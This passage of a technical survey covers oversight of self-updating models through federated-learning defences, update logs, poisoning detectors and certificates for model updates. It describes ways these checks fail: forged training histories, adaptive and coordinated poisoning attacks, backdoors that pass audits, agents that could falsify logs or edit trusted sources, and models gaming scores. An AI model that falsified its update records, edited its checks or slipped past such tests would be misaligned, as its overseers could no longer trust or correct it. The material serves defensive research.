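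Such a log provides most of what Akhtyamov's supervisor requires, but it does not give a readable account of everything the update did. For example, SEAL's gradual forgetting would not have shown in the text of its self-edits. An operator can use the data and lineage to trace where an update came from, but still needs tests to find out what it changed in the model's behaviour.

### A weight change outside the log

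A log of updates also misses any change that comes from outside the update process. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes a case from a test comparing language models for a tool that explains security flaws in code. The models ran on a laptop under Ollama, a program for running language models locally. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically converted them to a newer format and switched to the new weight files mid-test, so the first requests ran on the old files and the rest on the new ones. One model's new file was byte-for-byte identical to the weights of the model it was supposed to be compared with.

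Ghifiardi and Rachman at first recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their report listed weights that had not produced most of the answers. They now check the hashes again after each part of a test, and plan to check before and after every response and throw out any result where the hash changed or is missing. A self-updating model's log should therefore tie each answer to a hash of the weights that produced it. Otherwise an operator who traces a strange answer back through the log may examine the wrong update.

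### Why the weights cannot prove a removal

An operator who has removed the effect of some bad training data may have to convince an outsider of it. Thudi and colleagues argue that showing the cleaned weights are close to those of the retrained reference does not prove the removal, because different data can lead to the same weights.

At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. Many batches have nearly the same average. For instance, two examples that would change a weight by 1 and 3 give a step of 2, and so do two that would change it by 0 and 4. A dishonest operator can therefore go through the training history and, for each batch that contained the unwanted example, look for a substitute that gives almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it works on standard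 models and datasets. The forged history is plausible, leaves out the unwanted example, and ends at the weights the operator already had, so under the closeness test the example counts as removed even though the model hasn't changed.

A detailed training log doesn't prove that data was removed from a model. Thudi and colleagues consider a format called proof of learning, which saves the intermediate weights, examples and settings for each step. A verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if the results match within a tolerance that allows for rounding, but a forged batch can produce a result within that tolerance. The researchers conclude that an operator can prove only that it ran a particular removal procedure, and only if outsiders can audit that procedure. They suggest verifiable computation, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran as specified.

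The argument is aimed at operators who lie. An honest operator can still learn something from comparing a repaired model with a retrained one. A backdoor can also be tested more directly, by checking whether the model still responds to the trigger. If it does, the backdoor is still harmful, whether the recorded history of the weights is true or forged. False records are a more pressing concern for a self-updating model, because the model that made a suspect update may also have supplied the information in the log.

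### Who writes to the log

In federated learning, the server writes the log and clients have no access to it. SEAL and the self-rewriting experiments have a similar separation, because a program other than the model applies each update and could keep the record. Irregular's coding agent had no such separation, and an agent with that much access could omit a log entry or write a misleading one, even without intending to deceive.

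Ghifiardi and Rachman propose dividing the work among four roles with separate accounts and storage permissions. A proposer, which may be an AI, suggests changes but has no access to the live system. An operator runs approved jobs and records the versions. An independent evaluator holds the test data, and a release owner decides what goes into use. They have not yet run this process. In this scheme, the model can supply the training data and its reasons for an update, which should be logged as the model's own account. The training software records what it can observe directly, such as the hashes of the old and new weights, the seed and the settings. The approver entry needs similar care, since in Akhtyamov's simulation it holds the name of the software that ran the test, and no human signed anything.

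A rollback must also leave the audit log intact, because the log contains the evidence of what went wrong. The recipe archive of Cheong and colleagues, by contrast, has to be rolled back with the weights. The operator therefore needs two records, one that the model reads and an append-only log that the model cannot change.

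## Finding poisoned updates by comparing clients

A federated server can defend against poisoned updates without seeing anyone's data, either by combining updates with a rule that gives extreme values little influence or by identifying and excluding the clients that send bad updates. Both methods need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. They also need something to compare each update with, such as the other clients' updates, the same client's earlier ones or an update the server computes itself.

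### Rules that limit the damage

If the server takes a plain average, one client can move the global model by any amount. Suppose five clients with equal shares send +1, +2, +3, +7 and +50 for the same weight, and the last client is malicious. The average is 12.6, while the four honest values average 3.25.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each weight separately. For the median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for that weight. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 50, the median is 3. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops 1 and 50 and averages 2, 3 and 7, which gives 4. Neither result would change if the malicious client sent 5,000 instead of 50.

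The malicious client still has some influence. By choosing what it sends, it can move the median anywhere between 2 and 3, and the trimmed mean anywhere between 2 and 4. It can push in the same direction every round, and it can shift the result further when honest clients disagree more. If the honest values were 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, it could only move the median between 3.0 and 3.1.

Both rules also fail when there are too many malicious clients. If three of the five send 50, the median is 50. The trimmed mean can fail with only two. With k = 1 and values of 1, 2, 3, 50 and 50, the server averages 2, 3 and 50 and gets 18.3. So k must be at least the number of malicious clients, which the server doesn't know, and less than half the number of clients.

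*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested how well the trimmed mean and the median protect a model, and how much accuracy they lose. One test used 100 clients and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With no attack, the error rate was 16% for plain averaging. It was higher for the trimmed mean (24%) and the median (25%) because both rules discard honest clients' values. When 20 clients were malicious, an untargeted attack designed for these rules raised the error to 72% and 75% respectively, and a backdoor worked on 96% of triggered images under either rule. The same kind of backdoor almost never worked on handwritten digits, an easier task.

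Neither rule identifies the malicious client, so the client stays in the system, and an operator who later wants to undo its effects doesn't know which client's updates to remove.

### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that an honest client trains on the same data in every round. The client's update should therefore change only because the global model has changed, and the server can compute that change exactly.

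In their setting, client i's update in round t, written gᵢᵗ, is the gradient of its loss at the current global model wₜ. The loss measures the model's error on the client's data, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. The server subtracts a small multiple of the combined gradient from the weights. Calculus links two successive gradients exactly:

gᵢᵗ = gᵢᵗ⁻¹ + Hᵢᵗ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

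Here Hᵢᵗ is the client's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, averaged along the straight line between the two models. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The server can't compute it, because it depends on the client's data, and for a model with a million weights it would have a trillion entries. FLDetector therefore uses one estimate, Ĥᵗ, for all clients. A standard algorithm called L-BFGS derives it from the last ten changes in the global model and in the combined update, without ever writing out the matrix. The predicted update is

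ĝᵢᵗ = gᵢᵗ⁻¹ + Ĥᵗ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

FLDetector looks for clients that depart from the training procedure, so it can miss a client that trains normally on bad data. In the three-client example from the start, an update is half the distance from the global weight to the client's best value, so it falls by 0.5 for every 1 that the global weight rises. The global weight rose from 0 to 3.2 in round 1, so the predicted round 2 updates are 1 − 0.5 × 3.2 = −0.6 for A and 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 for C. Both clients sent exactly those values. If C is a clinic with mislabelled records, its updates are still as predictable as any other client's, because it followed the procedure.

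The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and received updates and divides it by the total for all clients in that round. The client's suspicion score is the average of this over the last N rounds, with N = 10 in the experiments:

sᵢᵗ = (1/N) Σᵣ ( ‖ĝᵢʳ − gᵢʳ‖ / Σⱼ ‖ĝⱼʳ − gⱼʳ‖ )

Here r runs over the N rounds and j over the clients. A statistical test then checks whether the scores fall into more than one group by comparing how tightly they cluster with how tightly random scores would. If they do, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training. Methods such as FedRecover can repair the model with less computation than restarting.

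Detection needs far less storage than recovery. With 100 clients and a million four-byte weights, the server keeps each client's latest update and 20 vectors of recent changes. That comes to about 0.5 GB, compared with 0.8 TB for FedRecover's log.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients each, and on handwritten characters from 300 writers, with each writer as a client. In each test, 28% of the clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. Detection began at round 50 because the first few dozen rounds were unstable. On the handwritten characters, FLDetector caught every malicious client under all four attacks and all four aggregation rules, but wrongly flagged up to 20% of the honest ones. It did worst on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and a backdoor attack designed to look ordinary. There it missed 36% of the malicious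 clients and wrongly flagged 14% of the honest ones.

The Hessian term matters in some cases. When the researchers left it out and predicted that each client would repeat its last update, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 67% for the untargeted attack on the writers' data with median aggregation.

Removing the flagged clients protected the model when the server also used a robust aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with the median, the untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and training without the flagged clients gave 65.9%. Backdoors that had worked on more than 90% of triggered images worked on about 2% after the removal. With plain averaging on handwritten digits, FLDetector missed 3 of the 28 malicious clients, and one backdoor still worked on 99.6% of triggered images after the server removed the other 25. A detector therefore works best with a rule that tolerates the few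 attackers it misses.

FLDetector's score covers only recent rounds. When malicious clients alternated between 50 rounds of attack and 50 of normal behaviour, their scores rose quickly during each attack and then fell back to the level of honest clients. FLDetector can catch such clients about ten rounds into the first attack. A client that sent one bad update and then behaved normally might never stand out. The same might be true of a phone that takes part only occasionally, since its last update would be too old to predict from.

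### Comparing updates with the server's own

In FLTrust, the server has a reference of its own. It collects a small clean dataset, 100 examples in most tests, and trains on it in each round as a client would. (For its keyboard model, Google had employees type on Gboard to produce such data.) The server then compares the direction of each client's update gᵢ with that of its own update g₀. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A client's trust score TSᵢ is its cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

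g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σⱼ TSⱼ

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Client A sends (4, 3), which gets a trust score of 0.96 and needs no rescaling because its length is already 5. Client B sends (0, 10), which scores 0.8, and the server scales it down to (0, 5). Client C sends (60, −80), which points away from the server's update, so it scores 0 and has no effect despite its size. The combined update is (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.8 × (0, 5)) / 1.76, or about (2.2, 3.9).

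Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. Under untargeted attacks, its error was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack, and backdoors worked on at most 3% of triggered inputs. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the server's data could not have replaced the clients. Without the formula's floor at zero, the error was 28% even with no attack, and without the rescaling, one attack raised it to 94%.

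FLTrust depends on the quality of the server's data. On CIFAR-10, under an attack tuned to FLTrust, the error was 20% when the server's examples covered the ten classes evenly. The error rose to 27% when two-fifths of the examples came from one class, and to 68% when three-fifths did. When four-fifths did, training failed even without an attack. Cao and colleagues also say that FLTrust may not withstand poison in the server's dataset.

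A server can't see its clients' data, so it may not know what representative data would look like. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, therefore generate artificial data from the record of training. Their method, SafeFL, saves the first 25 or 30 global models. It then adjusts 100 artificial examples until training one saved model on them for 15 steps produces a model close to the one saved 15 rounds later. From then on, the server runs each client's model on these examples, groups the clients by loss and keeps the largest group.

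Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with seven earlier detectors on five image datasets. For three of the methods, the table gives the lowest and highest share of clients classified correctly across the datasets. In the three attack columns, 30% of clients were malicious, so a server that never flagged anyone would score 70%. FLTrust does not normally flag clients, so the researchers counted a client as honest if its model pointed the same way as the server's.

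| Method | No malicious clients | Untargeted attack | Untargeted attack and backdoor together | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 52–68% | 79–99% | 70–91% | 75–85% |
| FLTrust | 75–89% | 81–87% | 71–89% | 70–79% |
| SafeFL with clustering | 98–100% | 96–100% | 96–100% | 94–97% |
| Never flagging anyone | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

SafeFL's lead is large, but some of its reported results are odd. The columns for missed attackers and wrongly flagged honest clients match the accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped. A second version of SafeFL flags every client whose loss is above the median, which is half of them. With 30% malicious clients, it could classify at most 80% of clients correctly, yet its reported accuracy under attack is between 87% and 100%.

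### Honest clients with unusual data

All these methods rely on some mix of four assumptions: most clients are honest, malicious clients act independently, honest updates resemble one another, and attackers don't adapt to the defence. The third fails most often in ordinary use because clients' data differ. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) object in *FedSECA* that many robust rules still treat a large deviation as a sign of malice. In the five-number example, the client that sent +7 was honest. It might be the only hospital that treats a rare disease, but the median ignores how far its value lies from the others.

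Differences between clients' data can also make poisoned updates harder to detect. Li and Dai point out in *BackdoorIndicator* that existing backdoor defences perform inconsistently when malicious updates are statistically close to honest ones. Zhang and colleagues found that FLDetector's accuracy dropped once clients' data differed beyond a threshold that depended on the attack. Jia and colleagues also tested FLDetector and found that it often failed to identify the malicious clients accurately, and they attribute this to the same differences.

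The first column of the table, where every client is honest, is more worrying for an operator, since most servers are probably not under attack most of the time. FLDetector wrongly flagged between 32% and 48% of these clients. Zhang and colleagues report detection results only for runs with attackers, so their results don't contradict this. Dou and colleagues also started with a higher learning rate in the CIFAR-10 tests (0.15, against 0.001 for Zhang and colleagues), and larger steps may make a client's next gradient harder to predict.

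When an operator wrongly excludes a client, the model loses whatever it could have learned only from that client's data. Dou and colleagues therefore ignore a flagged client's update for one round and let the client return in the next. This is less drastic than removing the client, but it leaves the operator without a firm list of malicious clients for a later clean-up.

The alternative is to trace malicious clients after deployment, as Jia and colleagues do with records that the server saved during training. Their method correctly classified all or nearly all clients in every experiment. A simplified version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10. Waiting gives the investigator better evidence, but the backdoored model is in use in the meantime.

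### Malicious majorities and coordinated attackers

Benjamin and colleagues assume only an honest majority, which they call a common assumption of most robust rules. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing detectors become ineffective when malicious clients are in the majority. The median fails in that case because malicious clients can control the middle value, and SafeFL has the same weakness because it keeps the largest group. FLDetector flags the group with the higher scores, whatever its size, but it estimates the Hessian from the combined update, which a malicious majority could control. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy began to fall with only 20 to 30 malicious clients out of 100, depending on the attack.

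An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee one in each round. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 10 clients at random, at least six of them will be malicious in about one round in 21. Picking more clients per round makes this much rarer. The server also can't tell from the updates whether most clients are honest, because an attacker may control many fake clients.

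FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, since its reference comes from the server. On handwritten digits, it kept the error low with up to 90% malicious clients under existing attacks. Against attacks tuned to FLTrust, it tolerated up to roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) describes a detector based on confidence scores that gave better accuracy than existing defences with 25%, 50% and 75% malicious clients. Outperforming methods that assume an honest majority is not a demanding test at 75%, though, because that assumption no longer holds.

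A small share of malicious clients can do serious damage if they are coordinated. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests attacks in which one controller, with knowledge of the server's defence, directs all the malicious clients. Against MUD-HoG, a detector that uses clients' past updates, an attack with only 10% of clients malicious cut accuracy from 91% to 67% on handwritten digits and from 70% to 10%, the level of random guessing, on CIFAR-10. The damage was worst when the attack began in round 1, before the detector had any history. The trimmed mean held up better, but it also failed once more than 30% of clients were malicious. The attack was weaker when three controllers shared the malicious clients. On pictures of clothing, with 10% of clients malicious, the model recovered to nearly 75% accuracy, whereas one controller had kept it below 35%.

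Shaaban and colleagues also built a defence that uses FLDetector's prediction formula with a separate Hessian estimate for each client, and then repairs the model. The repaired model's accuracy returned to 88–93% on digits and 77–86% on clothing, with between 5% and 45% of clients malicious. The researchers give no error rates for the detector and report no test in which the controller tuned its attack to this detector.

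Adaptive attacks are the hardest test for any defence. Zhang and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, with malicious clients keeping their updates close to FLDetector's predictions. Detection accuracy fell, but the backdoor seldom worked, because staying close to the prediction limited the harm each update could do. The results in the last column of the table are less encouraging. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust was at most 9 points better than never flagging anyone, and FLDetector at most 15. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that there may be stronger attacks on FLTrust than their own.

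### When there is only one contributor

A self-updating model produces one update at a time, so the median is just that update, and a trimmed mean would have nothing left to average. FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores, so a lone contributor's score cancels out. Any update with a positive score therefore enters at full weight, with only its length limited. This reduces FLTrust to a simple acceptance test, a yes-or-no check against the operator's own data.

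FLDetector's prediction doesn't carry over either, because it depends on a client training on the same data each time. SEAL trains on a new passage for each update, so a sound update can differ greatly from the one before it.

An operator could create several contributors artificially by training separate copies of the same weights on five self-edits for one passage, as in SEAL's outer loop, then taking the median for each weight or discarding the odd one out. That might catch a garbled self-edit or an unlucky random seed. It would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because all five updates would contain it, and if one differed, the operator might be discarding the only correct one. The same model writes all five self-edits, much as a single controller directs Shaaban and colleagues' malicious clients, so agreement among the updates is weak evidence that they are sound.

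## Testing a self-written update before accepting it

The operator of a self-updating model has no other clients to compare an update with. Before accepting an update, the operator can instead test it against the model's own past, trusted data or judges, the version now in use, or a set of weights known to be safe.

### Comparing an update with the model's past

FLDetector's predictions don't suit a model that trains on new material each time, but an operator could use a looser rule and reject any update that is unusually large compared with recent ones. Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the rule allows each update to be up to 10% larger than the one before, a series in which each update is 5% larger will pass every check, yet after 50 updates they will be more than 11 times as large as at the start. A fixed baseline would reveal this drift, but it could also flag a legitimate change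 of task, such as a move from legal documents to computer code.

Recent training can also distort a model's judgment of new claims. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), small language models learned facts from a stream of true and false claims. The claims came from outside, but training text that a model writes itself could contain the same errors. One check compared each claim with the answer the model would have given, and held the claim back if it was about 400 times less probable per token. In a pilot that used the current version of the model for this comparison, the check held back 46% of the true claims, because recent training had made the model overconfident in the patterns it had just learned. Using the original model instead solved that problem.

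The original model held back 76% of the lies about facts it knew and 27% of true new facts, but also about three-quarters of legitimate updates, such as news that an office has a new holder. A random lie about a known fact looked more suspicious than a random legitimate update only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The check flags claims that contradict what the model has learned, whether or not they are true, so it also protects mistakes from the model's original training. Someone with a copy of the model can run the check in advance and submit only the lies that pass.

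### Judges and trusted sources

Metales and Grabenheinrich's main experiments used the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model. The stream of claims mixed 400 true facts about invented people, which the model could not have learned earlier, with lies about such people and false versions of real facts. In most tests, 30% of the claims were lies. The software read the claims in batches of 16, used up to three checks to decide which to accept, and trained a LoRA adapter on those.

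The first check accepted only surprising claims, meaning those whose tokens the model gave an average probability below about 37%. Several recent methods similarly select training text that the model rates as improbable, because such text is likely to be new. Lies about facts the model has already learned always pass this check, and a model trained on claims selected by surprise alone absorbed 99–100% of these lies. A model trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims absorbed 89%.

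The second check required an outside verifier to approve each claim. With simulated judges that were right 60–90% of the time, the share of lies the model learned closely followed the share the judge approved. Real judges were more cautious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a trusted source for half of the invented people, approved only about 2 of roughly 170 lies in each run. But it also rejected almost every true claim that lacked a source, so the model learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% with a perfect judge. Two smaller judges accepted only 30% and 40% of legitimate updates that had a source, because they relied on their own beliefs even though their instructions said the source was correct.

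The third check was a statistical test with rollback. After each batch, the software measured how strongly the updated model preferred the true answer over a false one on up to 200 unrelated facts. If the preference had weakened more than it did in clean training, the software restored the previous adapter and optimizer state. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test rolled back about 38 of roughly 70 batches per run. It reduced the share of lies in what the model learned only from 15.3% to 14.7%, while the share of true new facts the model learned fell from 67% to 40%.

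Metales and Grabenheinrich intended this test as their main safeguard. It failed because a lie about one fact barely affects answers about others, and because rolling back a batch discards the true claims along with the lies. They suggest that questions closely related to each incoming claim might work better, but did not test this.

To recover legitimate updates, they also accepted claims that contradicted the original model if a trusted source stated the same thing. The table shows results with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time and sources for half of the claims.

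| Checks | Legitimate updates learned | Lies about known facts believed | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 99% | 100% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 90% | 18% | 44 |
| Also the original model's beliefs | 24% | 7% | 32 |
| Also the trusted-source route | 62% | 9% | 24 |

No lies entered through the source route when attackers could not plant sources. When the researchers planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the model believed 29% of those lies instead of 8%. Lies rose to 65 per 1,000 claims learned, compared with 41 using the judge and surprise alone. Outdated sources let in no lies, but they reduced the share of legitimate updates learned from 63% to 48%.

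The source therefore has to be beyond the author's control. An agent with access as broad as that of Irregular's coding agent might be able to edit the documents used in the check, and whatever it wrote there would then pass.

Trusted data can also guide training, before there is a finished update to test. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model on data its users upload, some of which may be harmful. In the method that worked best, the company stores prompts the model should refuse, together with the safe model's raw outputs on them. Training then minimises

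loss on the user's data + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the new model's output on a stored prompt x, z is the saved output, and λ sets how much the difference counts. This method kept models safer than ordinary fine-tuning in tests on three tasks and three model families, with both harmless and poisoned data.

Another method they tested resembles FLTrust, but while FLTrust ignores a client whose update points away from the server's own, this method removes only the conflicting part of each training step. If the step computed from the user's data is (3, −4) and the step computed from the stored safety examples is (0, 1), the model takes the step (3, 0). For small enough steps, the loss on the stored examples doesn't rise, but behaviour that the examples don't cover can still change.

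### Certifying that accuracy has not fallen

The operator can also compare the new version with the one now in use. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that case cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to reduce the number of labels, or correct answers supplied by people, that a test needs.

Suppose the old and new versions both process 10,000 requests and disagree on 300. Without any labels, the operator knows that the new version's accuracy on these requests is at most 3 percentage points lower. If people then label the 300 cases and find that the old version was right on 120 and the new one on 100, accuracy has fallen by 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. Labeling the other 9,700 requests would not change this difference, because both versions gave the same answers.

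Balachandran's method, DISCERN, first estimates the rate of disagreement from unlabelled requests. If the upper limit of that estimate is below the operator's tolerance, DISCERN certifies the update without labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN gives each labelled case more weight to make up for those skipped. It then either certifies that accuracy has fallen by less than the tolerance or raises an alarm that accuracy has fallen.

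The statistical guarantee is that the chance of ever issuing a false verdict is at most 5%, or another level the operator sets, however often the operator looks at the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary test limits this chance only for a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee holds only if the choice of cases to label does not depend on the correct answer, so an operator who labels requests because users complained about them would break it.

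In the main tests, on 715 pairs of classifiers with a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Those with too much disagreement for the label-free route needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every request. DISCERN caught 98.6% of the injected regressions of 2 points or more and raised no false alarms. Balachandran also tested 70 pairs of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, which classified the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles. DISCERN caught about 92% of such regressions in these models. The guarantee doesn't extend to open-ended chat, where two different replies can be equally good.

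Small losses can accumulate over a series of approvals even if every certificate is correct. Twenty updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass a 1-point tolerance and together lose 18 points. DISCERN can divide its 5% error budget among successive updates to keep the chance of any false verdict in the whole series below 5%, but this does not prevent such losses. An operator could catch them by also comparing each new version with a fixed early one.

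### Certifying where an update acted

An update that breaks as many answers as it fixes would pass an accuracy test. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on medical questions. The update changed 22.1% of the model's answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its other answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so the update would have passed a no-regression test there, even though 7.7% of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

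Their certificate limits such changes. Before training, the developer states which inputs the update may affect and publishes a hash of the statement, so that nobody can change the scope later. After training, the operator runs both versions on requests outside that scope and counts the answers that differ, which Usama and Qadir call leakage. This comparison needs no labels. If the true leakage is above the limit, the chance of issuing a certificate is at most 5%, again regardless of when the operator stops testing.

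If an update changed 2% of out-of-scope answers, the chance that 149 random out-of-scope requests would show no change is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. Certifying with 95% confidence that an update changes at most 2% of these answers therefore takes about 149 requests, even if the update changes none of them. The method for a limit fixed in advance needs 172 requests, and a version that is valid for every limit at once needs 451. If the update actually changes 1% of out-of-scope answers, the medians rise to 1,070 and 2,340, because some changes appear in the sample.

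None of the plain LoRA updates to the two main models met even a 5% limit. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the old version's answers on unlabelled prompts in the same format, leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to as little as 1.4%. That update was certified at 5% after 650 requests, though it lost part of its small medical gain. Similar updates passed on a model with 72 billion weights. These results are for multiple-choice and classification questions. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of replies from an unchanged model, so no update could be certified.

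The certificates also cover successive updates. If the latest version answers a question differently from the original, at least one update must have changed the answer, so the total drift outside all the declared scopes is at most the sum of the individual leakages. After four updates with the added penalty, drift in one model was 4.3%, compared with a certified limit of 12.0%. But with 5% leakage per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules out any amount of drift.

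An operator can use either certificate without knowing how the model wrote its update. However, the operator should set the scope or cap its size, because a model that chose its own scope could declare that an update may affect every input, which would make leakage zero by definition. In Irregular's experiment, for example, the scope would have been translating requests into the query language. If the updated model no longer refused a request it should refuse, that would count as leakage, provided that the test traffic included such requests.

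### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, work out which weights are acceptable before the model produces an update, whereas all the tests above examine the update afterward. They give each weight a lower and an upper limit, and these limits form a box around the current model. They prove that every model in the box meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task. If an update would take a weight outside its limits, the software sets that weight to the nearest limit. The guarantee holds for any training method and any training data, including data chosen by an attacker.

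The proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input is 1 and its weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The method computes such a range for every unit, then uses the final ranges to find the lowest accuracy any model in the box could have. An optimiser enlarges the box as long as that accuracy remains acceptable. The accuracy requirement applies to all future inputs, but the software can measure accuracy only on a sample, so the guarantee includes a margin. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the certified accuracy must exceed the required accuracy by about 3.9 points.

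These ranges become too wide in deep networks. Suppose two units both copy the output above and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method tracks only that each copy lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so it allows for anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the optimiser has to make the box very narrow, especially in the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave those layers practically frozen.

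The largest network they certified as a whole had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, and classified handwritten digits. For ResNet18, a larger image classifier, they updated only the last layer after the first task. For language models, they updated a single layer that classified text from the models' fixed outputs. These updates are far smaller than SEAL's adapters, which alter a seven-billion-weight model.

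The safety guarantee also limits how much the model can learn. In one digits test, a model whose weights were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its next task. Using a few examples of the future task to decide which weights to hold fixed raised this to 73%. For a self-updating model, the guarantee holds through any number of updates as long as the weights stay in the box. But if later tasks also need protection, the weights must stay in the overlap of several boxes, which leaves less and less room to learn.

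### Why repeated tests overstate progress

A test loses value when its results influence what the operator tries next. Suppose a model proposes 20 edits, none of which changes its true accuracy of 50%. Scores on 100 problems typically vary by about 5 points by chance, so the best of the 20 will score around 59%. An operator who keeps that edit and reports its score would report a 9-point gain even though accuracy hadn't changed. Testing the edit on fresh problems, rather than the same 100, would reveal the error.

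Stopping a test as soon as the update passes also raises the error rate. Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five requests and stopped once it looked good enough. The auditor wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the allowed limit, more than six times the intended 5%. Methods designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

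The problem grows when updates build on one another. If an operator picks a version because of its results on a set of test requests, the next update starts from a model that depends on those requests. The requests are then no longer an independent test, even though the model never trained on them. Usama and Qadir show that an operator can correct for this by allowing for every version that could have resulted. With four candidates per update, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories by the fifth update, so the fifth certificate needs correspondingly stronger evidence. Testing each update on fresh requests is simpler.

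A score can also rise because the scoring excludes some outputs. In an experiment by Ghifiardi and Rachman, a shorter prompt appeared to raise the share of a model's explanations that were based on the evidence shown, from 56% to 72%. Part of the gain came from excluding explanations that cited nothing. Counting them as failures reduced the figure to 65%. The researchers rejected the shorter prompt under a rule they had set beforehand, because the model's advice on repairing the code had become worse. A model that searches for edits that raise its score could find this kind of loophole without intending to deceive.

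### Why a backdoor can pass

As in federated learning, a backdoor passes any test that lacks its trigger. If the trigger appears in one request per million, a test on 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Even a test that included it might approve the update. The backdoor would change one answer in a million, far below a 1% or 2% tolerance, so a certificate of no regression or of limited leakage could be correct even though the backdoor is present. DISCERN might not request any labels, because the two versions would agree on almost everything. A box in weight space can also admit a backdoored update if its requirement covers only accuracy on ordinary inputs.

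Usama and Qadir found a less extreme example of an average that hid a large change. They trained a model on false versions of known facts, with their penalty in place. Only 5.3% of its out-of-scope answers changed overall, but about nine in ten changed for questions about entities related to the edited ones. An operator who knows that a group matters can certify it separately. DISCERN also supports separate verdicts for parts of the traffic, and found 89% of the regressions that Balachandran had placed in particular groups. But an operator can't set aside a test group for an unknown trigger. If a self-written update contains a backdoor, the stored training text may be the better place to look, since the trigger may appear there.

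### Separating the judge from the author

In the self-rewriting experiments, the model received an independent score for its edit but decided whether to submit it. A model that also chose the test problems, or saw the score after every attempt, would have more ways to approve a bad edit. Ghifiardi and Rachman's planned process avoids this with the rule "The loop never grades itself." The proposer sees only development problems, and the software blocks any run that touches the reserved problems during development. The process also bars the person who approves a release from being the only reviewer of their own research.

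Using a different model as the judge doesn't make its errors independent of those made by the check against the original model's beliefs. The two smaller judges in Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiments accepted 42 lies about known facts between them. The belief check would have held back 62% of these, compared with 77% of all lies about known facts. The sample is small, but it suggests that lies that pass one check are somewhat more likely to pass another, and an attacker would look for lies that pass both.

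A federated server is separate from the clients whose updates it judges. An operator can preserve this separation for a self-updating model by keeping the test data, the sources and control over releases out of the model's reach. Comparing updates between peers cannot carry over in the same way, because another copy of the model is likely to share its mistakes.

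## Removing a client by replaying and recalibrating stored updates

After identifying a malicious client, the operator wants the model that training would have produced without it. Even with a full update log, deleting the client's entries gives the wrong model, as the two-round example with clients A, B and C showed, because the honest clients computed their updates from a model that the malicious client had already changed. The methods that work recalibrate the stored updates, which means correcting them to fit a model that the malicious client never influenced.

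### How the error grows

In a longer example, three clients with equal shares train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. A weight of 1 best fits the data of each of the two honest clients, and a weight of 13 best fits the malicious client's data. In each round, every client sends a step equal to a quarter of the distance from the current weight to that client's best value, and the server averages the steps.

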